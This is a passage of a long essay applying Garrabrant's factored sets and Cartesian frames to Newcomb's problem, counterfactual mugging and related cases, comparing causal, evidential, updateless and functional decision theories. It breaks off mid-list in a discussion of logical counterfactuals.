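For the umbrella carrier who looks out of the window, we can use three factors: the weather, what she does if it rains (A), and what she does if it's sunny. This gives eight elements. Let W record both the weather and whether she has an umbrella. A and the weather are different factors, so there is no influence. If it's sunny, W depends only on her plan for sun, so there are no stakes either, and A therefore observes rain.

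Her complete policy doesn't observe rain in this sense, because it includes her plan for sunny days, which matters when it isn't raining. Garrabrant therefore gives a second definition, for observing a partition. An agent observes a partition if the agent is orthogonal to it and we can split the agent into components, one for each part, such that each component makes no difference to W outside its own part. The umbrella carrier's two plans are components of this kind, so her complete policy observes the weather.

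If she doesn't look outside, her only choice is whether to carry the umbrella. That choice affects W in the sun too, so she doesn't observe rain. But suppose all she cares about is staying dry. In the sun she stays dry either way, so she now counts as observing rain even though she hasn't looked. This is an odd use of "observe", but it fits the idea of a safe assumption, because she can decide about the umbrella as if it were going to rain.

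**Transparent Newcomb.** The agent needs a reply to a full box and a reply to an empty one, which makes four policies. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem* calls them the one-boxer, the two-boxer, the conformist (who takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't) and the rebel (who does the reverse). We take the two replies as factors and add a third for whether the prediction is right. The eight elements lead to these worlds and payoffs:

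| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $0 |
| Conformist | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | empty, $1,000 | full, $1,001,000 |
| Rebel | empty, $0 | full, $1,001,000 |

Let A be the reply to a full box, E the event that the box is full, and W the payoff. Whether the box is full depends on A and on whether the prediction is right, so A's factor belongs to both histories and the no-influence condition fails. The no-stakes condition holds because A does not affect W when the box is empty. If the predictor is perfect, we can drop the third factor and the right-hand column without changing the result.

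**Counterfactual mugging.** Here two factors are enough, the coin and the agent's reply to Omega's request:

| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 |

Let A be the reply, E the event that the coin lands tails, and W the coin's result together with the money. The reply does not influence a fair coin. But if the coin lands heads, the reply determines whether the agent gets $10,000, so the no-stakes condition fails. If Omega paid nothing after heads, both conditions would hold, and the agent could assume tails and keep its $100.

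Garrabrant identifies these same failures. In his terms, the agent in transparent Newcomb doesn't observe the contents of the box, and the agent in counterfactual mugging doesn't observe the result of the coin toss.

### The same cases as Cartesian frames

Cartesian frames give the same results. We saw that rain is observable in the four-row umbrella matrix but not in the two-row one.

The transparent Newcomb table is already a frame, with the policies as rows and the predictor's accuracy as columns. An event can be observable only if each column lies entirely inside or outside it. Each column contains both full and empty boxes, so the agent can't observe that the box is full, and giving it more policies wouldn't help. With a perfect predictor, only the left-hand column remains. The one-boxer and the conformist then ensure that the box is full, and the other two policies ensure that it is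 empty. The agent therefore controls whether the box is full, so it still can't observe this, because no event is both controllable and observable.

In counterfactual mugging, each column has only one result of the coin toss, as observation requires, but the frame lacks a row the agent would need to observe tails. This row would be an option that matches "refuse" after tails and "pay" after heads, so the agent would keep the $100 after tails and collect the $10,000 after heads. Omega's rule excludes this option because the payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

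Both tests thus give the same reason for each failed observation. When the agent influences the event, some column contains worlds both inside and outside the event. When the agent's choice matters outside the event, some conditional rows are missing.

### What the other worlds are worth

We can't tell from this which action to take. When an observation fails, we know only that it may be unsafe to ignore the other worlds. We still need a rule for weighing them. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the best expected result over all the worlds, using the probabilities it had before it saw anything.

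In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the one-boxer and the conformist get $1,000,000, the two-boxer gets $1,000 and the rebel gets nothing. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the conformist expects $990,010 and the two-boxer $11,000. In counterfactual mugging, Nesov calculates the value of paying as

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that discards the other worlds reaches the opposite conclusions. After seeing a full box, it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. After tails, it compares a loss of $100 with no loss and refuses.

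A failed observation doesn't always change the decision. Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb is right only 50.01 per cent of the time. The box's contents still depend on the agent's reply, so the no-influence condition fails just as it does with a perfect predictor. But the two-boxer expects about $300 more than the conformist, so both kinds of agent take both boxes when they see the million. The updateless agent gains by leaving the $1,000 only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent.

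The updateless agent also has to decide which worlds to count. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of the two, and that p is the probability of meeting No-mega. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 as a policy and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 per cent. Most people would give both beings a tiny probability, and the choice then depends on how likely the two are relative to each other. One participant objected that an agent already facing Omega has no reason to go back to its old probabilities. Another replied that the agent can still treat the two beings differently, because a policy specifies what to do on meeting each.

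### "But you can see the money"

Critics object that these verdicts ignore what the agent has already observed. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent who sees a million in the box should obviously take both boxes, since it is then guaranteed $1,000 more. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, defends a general principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if an agent is certain which state it is in and what each action would yield, it should choose the action that yields the most. The principle requires an agent who has seen the million to take both boxes, and an agent who knows that the coin landed tails to keep the $100.

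In MacAskill's own example, the agent must take one of two open boxes. It can see that the left one contains a bomb, and taking the right one costs $100. A highly reliable predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that the agent would take the right box. MacAskill objects that, under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box even though it knows it will burn to death. The theory's rationale is that an agent with this policy would almost always find no bomb and save $100. In Garrabrant's terms, the agent doesn't observe the bomb, since whether it is there depends on how the agent would respond to it.

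Garrabrant's definition allows for the agent seeing the bomb perfectly well, because "observe" in his sense has little to do with perception, as the example of the umbrella carrier who only wants to stay dry showed. So the critic hasn't found a mistake in the definition. But the definition doesn't refute the critic either, because the critic can drop the word "observe" and say that the agent's knowledge is what matters, and that the agent knows there is a bomb.

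Defenders can point to the disadvantages of acting on what one sees. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one-boxing in transparent Newcomb is equivalent to paying in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. In town, the traveller can see that she is safe and gains nothing more by paying, yet some philosophers who would take both boxes would also pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares add that causal and evidential agents who knew in advance that they would face transparent Newcomb would commit to one-boxing. An evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold, because without one it takes both boxes and most likely gets only $1,000.

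Schwarz replies that whether one-boxers do better depends on how we measure success. Among agents who see a million, those who take both boxes leave with more, as they do among agents who see an empty box. One-boxers do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent finds the box full. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

### Does the choice of A decide the answer?

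A critic could also object that the verdict follows from how the models were set up. In transparent Newcomb, A was the agent's reply to a full box, which is part of its policy. The predictor responds to the policy, so A influences the contents. If A stood for what the agent does once the box is in front of it, the result might differ.

The simplest model for testing this makes the box's contents a separate factor, alongside the two replies. Both conditions then hold, and the agent observes the contents just as the umbrella carrier observes rain. But factors are independent, so in this model the box is no more likely to be full for one-boxers than for two-boxers. The model fits a predictor that guesses at random, not the one Drescher described.

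A better model splits the agent's reply to a full box into two factors. The first is the agent's disposition, which the predictor reads, and the second, A, is whether the agent follows that disposition or departs from it at the last moment. The box's contents depend only on the disposition, and the predictor is usually right because agents usually follow their dispositions. A has no influence on the contents, and A makes no difference if the box is empty. So A observes that the box is full and can safely assume so, and an agent disposed to one-box would gain $1,000 by departing from its disposition.

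The objection is therefore partly right. Both models contain a reliable but fallible predictor, but they give opposite answers because they place the boundary between agent and environment differently. In one model the agent's choice includes whatever the predictor reads, while in the other it includes only what the predictor misses. We can use Garrabrant's definition to work out what follows from each model, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

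Defenders of functional decision theory do offer a reason. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 reply to MacAskill and others, gives the example of a person who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 when asked for 34 + 42. The person and the calculator both depend on the addition function. It argues that the predictor and the agent likewise both depend on the agent's decision procedure. On this view, we can't change the agent's choice while keeping the prediction fixed. In a factored set, a single factor would settle both. That seems right if the predictor is perfect, because there is no last-moment factor for it to miss. If the predictor is fallible, the critic can still ask why the agent should identify with the part of its decision that the predictor has already read.

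In counterfactual mugging, the critic can also respond by changing W. Suppose that after tails the agent no longer cares what would have happened after heads. We can represent this with a partition that has only three parts: the agent pays after tails, it refuses after tails, and the coin lands heads. This W doesn't distinguish between outcomes after heads, so the agent observes tails with respect to it and can keep its $100. Changing W doesn't help in transparent Newcomb, because the no-influence condition doesn't depend on W. So people can disagree about counterfactual mugging because they disagree about what to care about, but in transparent Newcomb they have to disagree about what the agent's choice affects.

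### Orthogonality as an assumption

So far we have treated orthogonality as a fact about the situation. Garrabrant suggests that it could also be an assumption an agent makes in order to decide. An agent that sees a coin has come up heads might assume that its decision doesn't affect the worlds where the coin came up tails. This may be only approximately true, but an agent smaller than the world it reasons about has to work with approximations.

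This gives a good account of ordinary observation. When people decide whether to take an umbrella in the rain, they don't consider how their choice would affect a sunny version of the same day. The assumption that it would have no effect on the sunny day is rarely exact, because someone might be predicting what we would do in other circumstances and treating us accordingly. But such effects are usually too small or too uncertain to change what we should do.

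It also makes the definition less all-or-nothing, because we can ask how much an agent loses by making an inexact assumption. In counterfactual mugging, the tails worlds contribute −$50 to the expected value of paying, and the heads worlds contribute $5,000. An agent that assumes its reply doesn't matter after heads leaves out by far the larger term. If Omega offered only $60 after heads, the omitted term would be $30, and refusing would be best with or without the assumption.

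The suggestion only partly answers the critic, though. It explains why an agent that normally relies on what it sees might make an exception for Omega, where the assumption behind its usual habit is badly wrong. But the figure of $5,000 comes from giving heads a probability of one half, as the agent did before the toss. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, it gives heads a probability of zero, so the expected loss from leaving out the heads worlds is also zero. We can count the omission as an error only if we already think the earlier probabilities are the right ones to use, which anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs denies.

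## Newcomb's problem in both frameworks

In the original Newcomb's problem, the opaque box stays shut until the agent has chosen, so the agent cannot react to its contents. The remaining difficulty is that the predictor fills the box before the agent acts, but the contents depend on what the agent is going to do, so it is tempting to put the decision first in the order of events.

### How an action can come before the money

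In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant takes this temptation seriously. Someone running a physics simulation that tracks every atom in the scene can usefully treat the filling of the box as earlier than the decision. But some of those atoms make up an agent, and Garrabrant thinks the agent shouldn't decide as though it couldn't change anything.

We could accept two kinds of "before", one for physics and one for agents. Garrabrant thinks this is right, but that it doesn't remove every loop. His example is a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So both programs find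 the proof and cooperate. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's. We could give each program its own direction of time, but Garrabrant isn't sure which direction would belong to which program, and he thinks the loop is an important part of the situation.

He hopes to remove such loops through abstraction, by letting a coarse version of something come at a different time from the detailed version. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the action comes before the box is filled, and the physical action comes after. With the FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the programs run.

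Pearl's graphs don't accommodate this easily. The detailed action determines its coarse summary, so the natural arrow runs from the detail to the summary, but we want the summary to come first. We could draw a path from the summary to the detail instead. But we could then add a second copy of the summary after the detail, and Garrabrant sees nothing to stop us from swapping the two copies. In a factored set, the two copies are the same partition, and a coarser partition is never later than a finer one.

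"Never later" is weaker than "earlier", so we should check that a factored set can produce the order Garrabrant wants. Suppose a full box is heavier than an empty one, so the agent's arm moves differently when it lifts the box. We use three factors: the number of boxes the agent takes, whether the predictor makes a mistake, and some random variation in the agent's muscles. The histories are:

- number of boxes taken: the number of boxes;
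- contents of the opaque box: the number of boxes and the predictor's mistake;
- exact movement of the arm: the number of boxes, the predictor's mistake and the muscular variation.

Each history strictly contains the one before it, so the coarse action is strictly before the contents, and the contents are strictly before the detailed action, with no loop. This works only because we made the number of boxes taken a factor. If the agent could change its mind after the predictor had read it, the number of boxes taken would have a larger history and might no longer come before the contents. The chess example on AXRP has the same limitation, because a player's expectation can come first only if it's accurate.

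The result is different for the FairBots. Let each side submit either FairBot or a program that always defects, and let the two submissions be the factors. Both sides cooperate if both submitted FairBot, and otherwise both defect. "Does the first program cooperate?" and "Does the second program cooperate?" are then the same partition, so there is no loop between two questions. If we also allow a program that always cooperates, the two partitions differ, because that program cooperates even when the other defects. Each question still has both submissions in its history, so each is before the other. The question of whether a proof of mutual cooperation exists has the same history. To put the proof strictly before the programs' runs, we would have to let the runs depend on something else, such as hardware timing.

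### Logical time

In *Against Time in Agent Models*, johnswentworth (2022) approaches the problem without factored sets. He compares an agent made of many parts to a network of computers. Suppose two computers each carry out two steps. Each computer's steps have a fixed order, but the other computer's steps can fall before, between or after them. No single timeline represents this, so he uses a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events unordered.

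Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, proposed a definition of logical time in the comments. He treats the points of a topological space as partial observations of a computation, and its open sets as propositions. One point is later than another if every proposition true at the earlier point is also true at the later one, so propositions can become true over time but not false. An agent moves forward in this order by making decisions, and what it knew before a decision remains valid afterwards.

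A small version of Newcomb's problem needs only three points: "undecided", "takes one box" and "takes both". The last two are both later than "undecided", and neither is earlier than the other. While undecided, the agent can rely on "the box is full" only if that will be true whichever decision it makes. So if the contents depend on the decision, the agent can't yet treat them as given.

Nesov hoped that reasoning at "the logical moment of decision", without using anything from its future, might help formulate functional decision theory and avoid spurious proofs, such as the proof that taking $10 would be worse, which led the agent to take $5. But someone still has to specify whether the box's contents depend on the decision. Abram Demski asked Nesov how his proposal compared with Cartesian frames and factored sets. Nesov explained his terms but offered no comparison, and said he had "just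 a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study".

### Three ways to factor four worlds

A search found no published model of the standard problem in either of Garrabrant's frameworks. There is little secondary literature on them, which is partly why Thomas Kehrenberg wrote *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*. This section therefore builds its own models from Garrabrant's published definitions, and he hasn't endorsed these models.

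The closest published analysis, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), uses game theory and Bayes nets, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence like Pearl's. It argues that there seem to be two conflicting recommendations because the usual statement of the problem allows two conflicting interpretations of the net. We find a similar split when we factor the four worlds 1F, 1E, 2F and 2E, where the number is how many boxes the agent takes and F or E means the opaque box is full or empty.

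As with any four-element set, there is one trivial factorization and three with two factors. The relevant partitions are the action, the contents and the accuracy of the prediction:

| Factors | Order in time | Is the action counterfactable? | What stays fixed when the action changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and contents | Neither is before the other, and both are strictly before accuracy | Yes | Contents |
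| Action and accuracy | Action is strictly before contents | Yes | Accuracy |
| Contents and accuracy | Contents are strictly before action | No | Contents or accuracy, depending on how we change it |

Suppose an agent took both boxes and found the opaque one empty, which is world 2E. Each choice of factors gives a definite answer to what would have happened if the agent had taken one box. If the factors are action and contents, the box stays empty and we get 1E, so the agent would have received $1,000 less. If the factors are action and accuracy, the prediction stays right and we get 1F, so the agent would have received $999,000 more.

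These answers match how people tend to read the story. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* describes a two-boxer who sees the predictor as an impressive psychologist in an ordinary physical world, where the present choice can't alter a closed box. The one-boxer, given the same track record, treats the predictor's accuracy as fixed and interprets everything else to fit it.

With contents and accuracy as factors, the order agrees with physical time, since the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. The action's history now contains both factors, so there are two ways to turn 2E into a world where the agent takes one box. Changing the accuracy gives 1E, and changing the contents gives 1F. The model allows both changes, so it doesn't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, although its order might seem to favour two-boxers.

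Naming accuracy as the agent's choice in this model doesn't describe the choice in the story, because the agent doesn't know the forecast and so can't simply decide to match it. If accuracy were the choice, the agent would choose whether to do what the predictor forecast or the opposite. Doing the opposite would be worth $1,000 more when the box is full and $1,000 less when it's empty. If q is the probability that the box is full, the agent should therefore conform when q is below one half and defy the forecast when q is above it.

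The trivial factorization is no more useful, because it puts none of the three partitions strictly before another. Changing the action can lead to either of the two worlds that contain the other action.

None of the four worlds specifies a clock time. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* makes the related claim that the paradox and its resolution stay the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice. The three factorizations would also stay the same, but our preferences among them might change. If the predictor filled the box after watching the agent leave, and occasionally made a mistake, I expect few people would still want to hold the contents fixed.

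### The two rival models as frames

The action is a factor in two of the models, so we can turn each of them into a Cartesian frame by making the action the agent. The model with action and contents gives the full-or-empty table from the start of the report, and the model with action and accuracy gives the right-or-wrong table. To get a recommendation, we add dollar values and one set of probabilities for the columns.

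As we calculated for those tables, if the odds on the contents are fixed, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever those odds are. If the odds on the prediction's accuracy are fixed instead, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the prediction is more than 50.05 per cent likely to be right.

Garrabrant's definitions of control and observation give the same results in both frames, so they don't help us choose between them. In both, the row for one-boxing contains the worlds 1F and 1E, and the row for two-boxing contains 2F and 2E. The agent can therefore ensure the same events in both frames, and it controls only how many boxes it takes. In either frame, it can observe only events that are certain or impossible.

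Morphisms do distinguish the two agents, because there is no morphism in either direction. The worlds record how many boxes the agent takes, so a morphism would have to match each action with itself. It would also have to match the column for a right prediction, which contains 1F and 2E, with a column of the full-or-empty table. But one of those columns contains 1F and 2F, and the other contains 1E and 2E. So neither agent counts as at least as strong as the other, even though they can ensure the same events.

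To model a perfect predictor, we can delete the wrong-prediction column from the right-or-wrong table. Only 1F and 2E remain, so the agent now controls the contents, because taking one box ensures that the box is full and taking both ensures that it's empty. We can't do the same in the full-or-empty table, because each column contains one right prediction and one wrong one.

Both tables are parts of a larger frame. Its columns cover every way the contents could depend on the action:

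| | Full regardless | Empty regardless | Full only for one-boxing | Full only for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

These columns are dependency hypotheses in Lewis's sense, although Lewis would assign zero probability to the last two once the box was closed. If we assume one of the first two columns, we get the full-or-empty table, and if we assume one of the last two, we get the right-or-wrong table.

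Let t be the probability of the column in which the box is full only for one-boxing, and u the probability of the column in which it's full only for two-boxing. The first two columns favour two-boxing by $1,000 each, so one-boxing is better overall when

(t − u) × $1,000,000 > $1,000.

This requires t to exceed u by only a tenth of a percentage point. By Lewis's own formula, an agent that is 99 per cent sure that its choice makes no difference to the contents, and gives the other 1 per cent to the column where one-boxing fills the box, should expect $9,000 more from one-boxing. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend two-boxing only if they are almost certain that the contents don't depend on the choice.

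That certainty may be justified, since we have no evidence that people can change the contents of closed boxes. But we, not the frame, supply it when we choose which columns to include and assign their probabilities.

### Can the statistics settle the order?

Suppose records of many agents show that the predictor was right about 99 per cent of the one-boxers and 99 per cent of the two-boxers. Then action and contents can't be the two factors. Factors are independent, so the box would be full with the same probability q for one-boxers and two-boxers. The predictor would then be right about a proportion q of the one-boxers and 1 − q of the two-boxers. These proportions add up to 100 per cent, so they can't both be 99 per cent.

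This means that causal decision theorists need a model with more factors than the action and the contents, but it doesn't refute two-boxing. They accept that the two are correlated, and they explain the correlation by a common cause.

If the prediction's accuracy is independent of the action, we can apply Garrabrant's inference rule, with the action as the first bit, the contents as the second and accuracy as "equal?". The prediction is sometimes wrong, so the action is strictly before the contents in every model that fits the data, including models with hidden factors. The proof assumes that the independence isn't an accident, and, as with the fair coin, it fails if the agents split evenly between the two actions.

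This apparent support for one-boxing depends on how we define the predictor's 99 per cent accuracy. We could instead mean that the predictor is right for 99 per cent of the full boxes and 99 per cent of the empty ones. Accuracy is then independent of the contents, and the same rule puts the contents strictly before the action.

The data in the two cases can look almost the same. In the first row below, 30 per cent of the agents take one box, and the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent. In the second row, 30 per cent of the boxes are full, and the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of box:

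| Accuracy is independent of | 1F | 1E | 2F | 2E | Inferred order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.297 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.693 | Action before contents |
| Contents | 0.297 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.693 | Contents before action |

The rows differ only in how often the two kinds of mistake occur. If the error rates fell between these cases, accuracy would be independent of neither the action nor the contents, and the rule would yield no conclusion. The thought experiment usually doesn't specify the probabilities this precisely. When we do specify them, we tend to choose equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers to simplify the calculation, which is a poor basis for deciding whether the action comes before the filling of the box.

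### A disposition, a misreading and a slip

A more realistic model includes the common cause. We can adapt the disposition model from transparent Newcomb, using three factors:

- the agent's disposition to take one box or both;
- whether the predictor misreads that disposition;
- whether the agent slips, meaning that it acts against its disposition.

Each factor has two values, so the set has eight elements. They lead to the same four worlds as before:

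| | Predictor reads correctly | Predictor misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take one, doesn't slip | 1F | 1E |
| Disposed to take one, slips | 2F | 2E |
| Disposed to take both, doesn't slip | 2E | 2F |
| Disposed to take both, slips | 1E | 1F |

The history of the action contains the disposition and the slip, and the history of the contents contains the disposition and the misreading. Neither history contains the other, so the action and the contents are unordered. The disposition is strictly before both and explains the correlation between them. The history of the prediction's accuracy contains the misreading and the slip, because the prediction is right if neither or both occur.

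Suppose 30 per cent of agents are disposed to take one box, and misreadings and slips each occur 1 per cent of the time. The predictor is then right about 96.7 per cent of the agents who take one box and 98.6 per cent of those who take both. It is less accurate for one-boxers because fewer agents are disposed to take one box, so agents who slipped make up a larger share of those who do. Accuracy is no longer independent of the action, so the rule can't be used to put the action first.

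The four-world models are all special cases of this one. If agents never slip, the action is the same as the disposition, so the factors are action and accuracy. If the predictor never misreads anyone, the contents match the disposition, so the factors are contents and accuracy. If we hold the disposition fixed, the slip determines the action and the misreading determines the contents, so the factors are action and contents.

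Garrabrant has a definition for comparing these cases. In the last part of his paper on factored sets, Garrabrant says that X is before Y given an event E if the history of X given E is contained in the history of Y given E. He calls this conditional time. He isn't sure that it has any important philosophical meaning, but he suggests using it where time seems to flow in different directions under different assumptions. In our model:

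- given that the agent doesn't slip, the action is strictly before the contents;
- given that the predictor doesn't misread the agent, the contents are strictly before the action;
- given the agent's disposition, neither is before the other.

These orders do not form a loop, because each holds under a different condition. A one-boxer who ignores slips and a two-boxer who takes the disposition as given can both be reasoning correctly from the same factored set. Conditional time makes their disagreement precise but gives no reason to prefer one condition over another.

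### Which part of this is the agent's choice?

The action isn't counterfactable in the eight-element model. Suppose the predictor correctly read an agent as disposed to take both boxes, and the agent took both. If we change its disposition, it takes only the opaque box and finds it full (1F). If we make it slip instead, it takes only the opaque box and finds it empty (1E). The question "What if it had taken one box?" doesn't specify which change we mean.

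We therefore have to decide which partition represents the agent's choice. The answer determines what the agent should do:

| What the agent chooses | What stays fixed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Its disposition | Whether the predictor misreads it and whether it slips | One-boxing, worth $990,010 against $10,990 |
| Whether to follow its disposition | Its disposition and the contents | Whatever leads to taking both boxes, worth $1,000 more |
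| The action as a whole | Nothing definite | No answer until we specify the change |

In the last case, filling in the missing detail evidentially makes one-boxing worth about $967,000 and two-boxing about $15,000, but the factored set doesn't require us to fill it in that way.

When the agent's choice is a single factor, it is counterfactable, so causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same action. Which action that is depends on the earlier decision about what to treat as the factor.

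Cartesian frames show the same thing through subagents. The eight-element table is a frame for an agent that controls both its disposition and whether it slips. One multiplicative subagent controls only the disposition, and the other controls only whether the agent slips. One-boxers advise the first subagent, and two-boxers advise the second.

The whole agent would do best to have a one-boxing disposition and then take both boxes. With a 1 per cent chance of a misreading, this is worth $991,000, compared with $990,000 for having the disposition and following it. This fits the distinction causal decision theorists draw between acquiring a disposition and acting on it.

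We can also represent the agent after its disposition has formed, by externalizing the disposition. This agent can choose a different action for each disposition, so it has four plans. Taking both boxes whatever its disposition does at least as well as any other plan in every column, because the disposition and any misreading have already fixed the contents of the boxes. Two-boxing is therefore the right advice for an agent that begins at this point, if such an agent exists.

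Someone who plans to look like a one-boxer and then take both boxes already has that plan when the predictor examines them, so a predictor that can read plans would forecast two-boxing. A deliberate last-minute switch to two boxes is therefore part of the agent's disposition, and the only remaining departures from it are slips such as a twitch of the hand, which nobody chooses. This is a good reason to think that the disposition is the only factor that could be the agent's choice, in which case the agent should take one box.

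*Notes on "Can you control the past"* supports a similar view. It describes an agent's decision algorithm as a much smaller fragment of the agent that can exist in more places than the full person. An instance of the algorithm can run before the full agent faces the boxes and affect whatever comes after that instance. This fits Garrabrant's idea that an abstract version of the action can come before the box is filled, and it does not imply that the person physically changes the past.

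But the argument works only if the predictor has access to the reasoning that leads to the choice. A predictor that relies on a questionnaire the agent filled in a year ago could still be right most of the time if people rarely change their minds, even though it has no access to the agent's current thinking. An agent that works through the problem carefully for the first time may then be doing something that the questionnaire didn't capture. In that case, its present deliberation belongs with the factor we called a slip, and the agent should take both boxes. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent's reasoning could have the same accuracy, so we also need to know how the predictor works before we can say which factor is the agent's choice.

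## Do the frameworks improve on existing decision theories?

To solve a decision problem, we have to list the agent's options, work out what depends on them, and rank them. The dispute over which factor in Newcomb's problem is the agent's choice concerns the options and what depends on them. We got recommendations from the models only by adding dollar values, probabilities and a rule for ranking. Established decision theories come with such a rule, and Garrabrant's frameworks don't:

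| | Options | What depends on the option | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Acts | Whatever the act is evidence for | Expected utility |
| Causal | Acts | Whatever the act causes | Expected utility |
| Timeless | Outputs of the computation the agent runs | Whatever that computation influences, including predictions of it | Expected utility |
| Updateless | Policies | Results in every world the agent first thought possible | Expected utility, with the original probabilities |
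| Functional | Outputs of the agent's decision function | Whatever follows, physically or logically, from the function's output | Expected utility, with the original probabilities |
| Cartesian frames | Any set, at any level of detail | One world for each option and state | None |
| Finite factored sets | Any partition we assign to the agent | Histories, and the order they give | None |

Most formal work on practical rationality evaluates acts that someone has already listed. Garrabrant and colleagues present Cartesian frames as a way to study the acts themselves before evaluating them. With a frame, we can change the level of detail, divide a team into its members, or remove the options that a commitment rules out. The decision theories in the table have no comparable tools.

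A Cartesian frame lists an agent's options but provides no way to rank them. Garrabrant and his co-authors write in their conclusion that it would be "useful to understand how the introduction of a probability measure over environments" affects the rest of the framework. Finite factored sets have probabilities, but they have neither utilities nor a rule for choosing between options.

A causal and an evidential decision theorist could therefore adopt either framework and keep disagreeing. The frameworks could still improve on existing theories if they gave a better account of what depends on the choice, which is where those theories differ.

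### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in 2010. He keeps Pearl's graphs but adds a node for the abstract computation the agent carries out. Arrows lead from this node to the agent's act and to anything that runs or predicts the same computation. The agent chooses as if setting the node's value, so in Newcomb's problem it takes one box and expects to find it full. But a timeless agent still updates on what it sees, so it keeps its $100 once Omega's coin has landed tails.

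In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, the agent does not update on what it observes. It picks the policy that looked best before it saw anything, so it pays. Functional decision theory combines the two ideas.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, puts these theories into a common notation. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable is paired with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent it faces.

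Let D be the act, R the decision rule, O the agent's observations and U its utility, and let "do" stand for one of Pearl's interventions. The theories then maximise different quantities:

- evidential: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- causal: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- functional: E[U | do(R = r)]

The causal formula cuts the link between the agent's rule and its act, so the act no longer carries any information about the prediction. The functional formula leaves out the observations and changes the rule, which affects both the act and the prediction. Combining the ingredients in other ways gives six theories:

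| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional, with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The last column covers a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy. In Schwarz's version, each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing shortens the agent's sentence by one year if the copy stays silent and by five years if the copy confesses, so a causal decision theorist confesses. An evidential agent whose copy matches it 99 per cent of the time expects 1.09 years from silence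 and 4.95 years from confessing, so it stays silent. It would do the same for any chance of a match above about 71 per cent.

This case separates two ideas that lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem. An updateless causal agent takes one box because the predictor has examined its decision rule, so a different rule would have produced a different prediction. The copy hasn't examined the agent's rule but runs the same source code, and physically changing what that code compiles to on one machine doesn't affect the other. To get cooperation, we have to suppose that the code compiles differently wherever it exists. MacDermott and colleagues call a model with this kind of intervention logical-causal.

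We can write both views as Cartesian frames. If the columns are the copy's two acts, confessing dominates. If the columns are "the copy does the same" and "the copy does the opposite", and we delete the second, the agent chooses between one year and five. As in Newcomb's problem, the definition of a frame does not determine which columns to use.

Garrabrant had earlier classified decision theories in a similar way, but he also distinguished between an agent that thinks of itself as controlling a particular physical act and one that thinks of itself as controlling what similar agents do in similar situations. MacDermott and his co-authors reduce his eight positions to six because this distinction makes no difference to an evidential theory. Evidence about what an agent does is also evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations, and vice versa.

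Frames aren't quite neutral about updating, though. The rows of the frame for transparent Newcomb are policies, and an updateless agent ranks whole rows. An agent that updates on seeing a full box would discard the worlds where the box is empty. It can't do this by deleting columns, because every column contains both full-box and empty-box worlds. It would have to delete individual cells, and the result would not be a frame. This is not an argument for updatelessness, because anyone who wants to update can start from a different table.

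### What if the function had returned something else?

Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would change if its decision function returned a different answer. But a function's outputs are mathematical facts, so if the function returns "two boxes", supposing that it returns "one box" is like supposing that 34 + 42 is 75. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat how to reason from one as the main open problem for their theory.

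Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, has three specific worries:

- Mathematicians who suppose something false for the sake of a proof accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function had returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.
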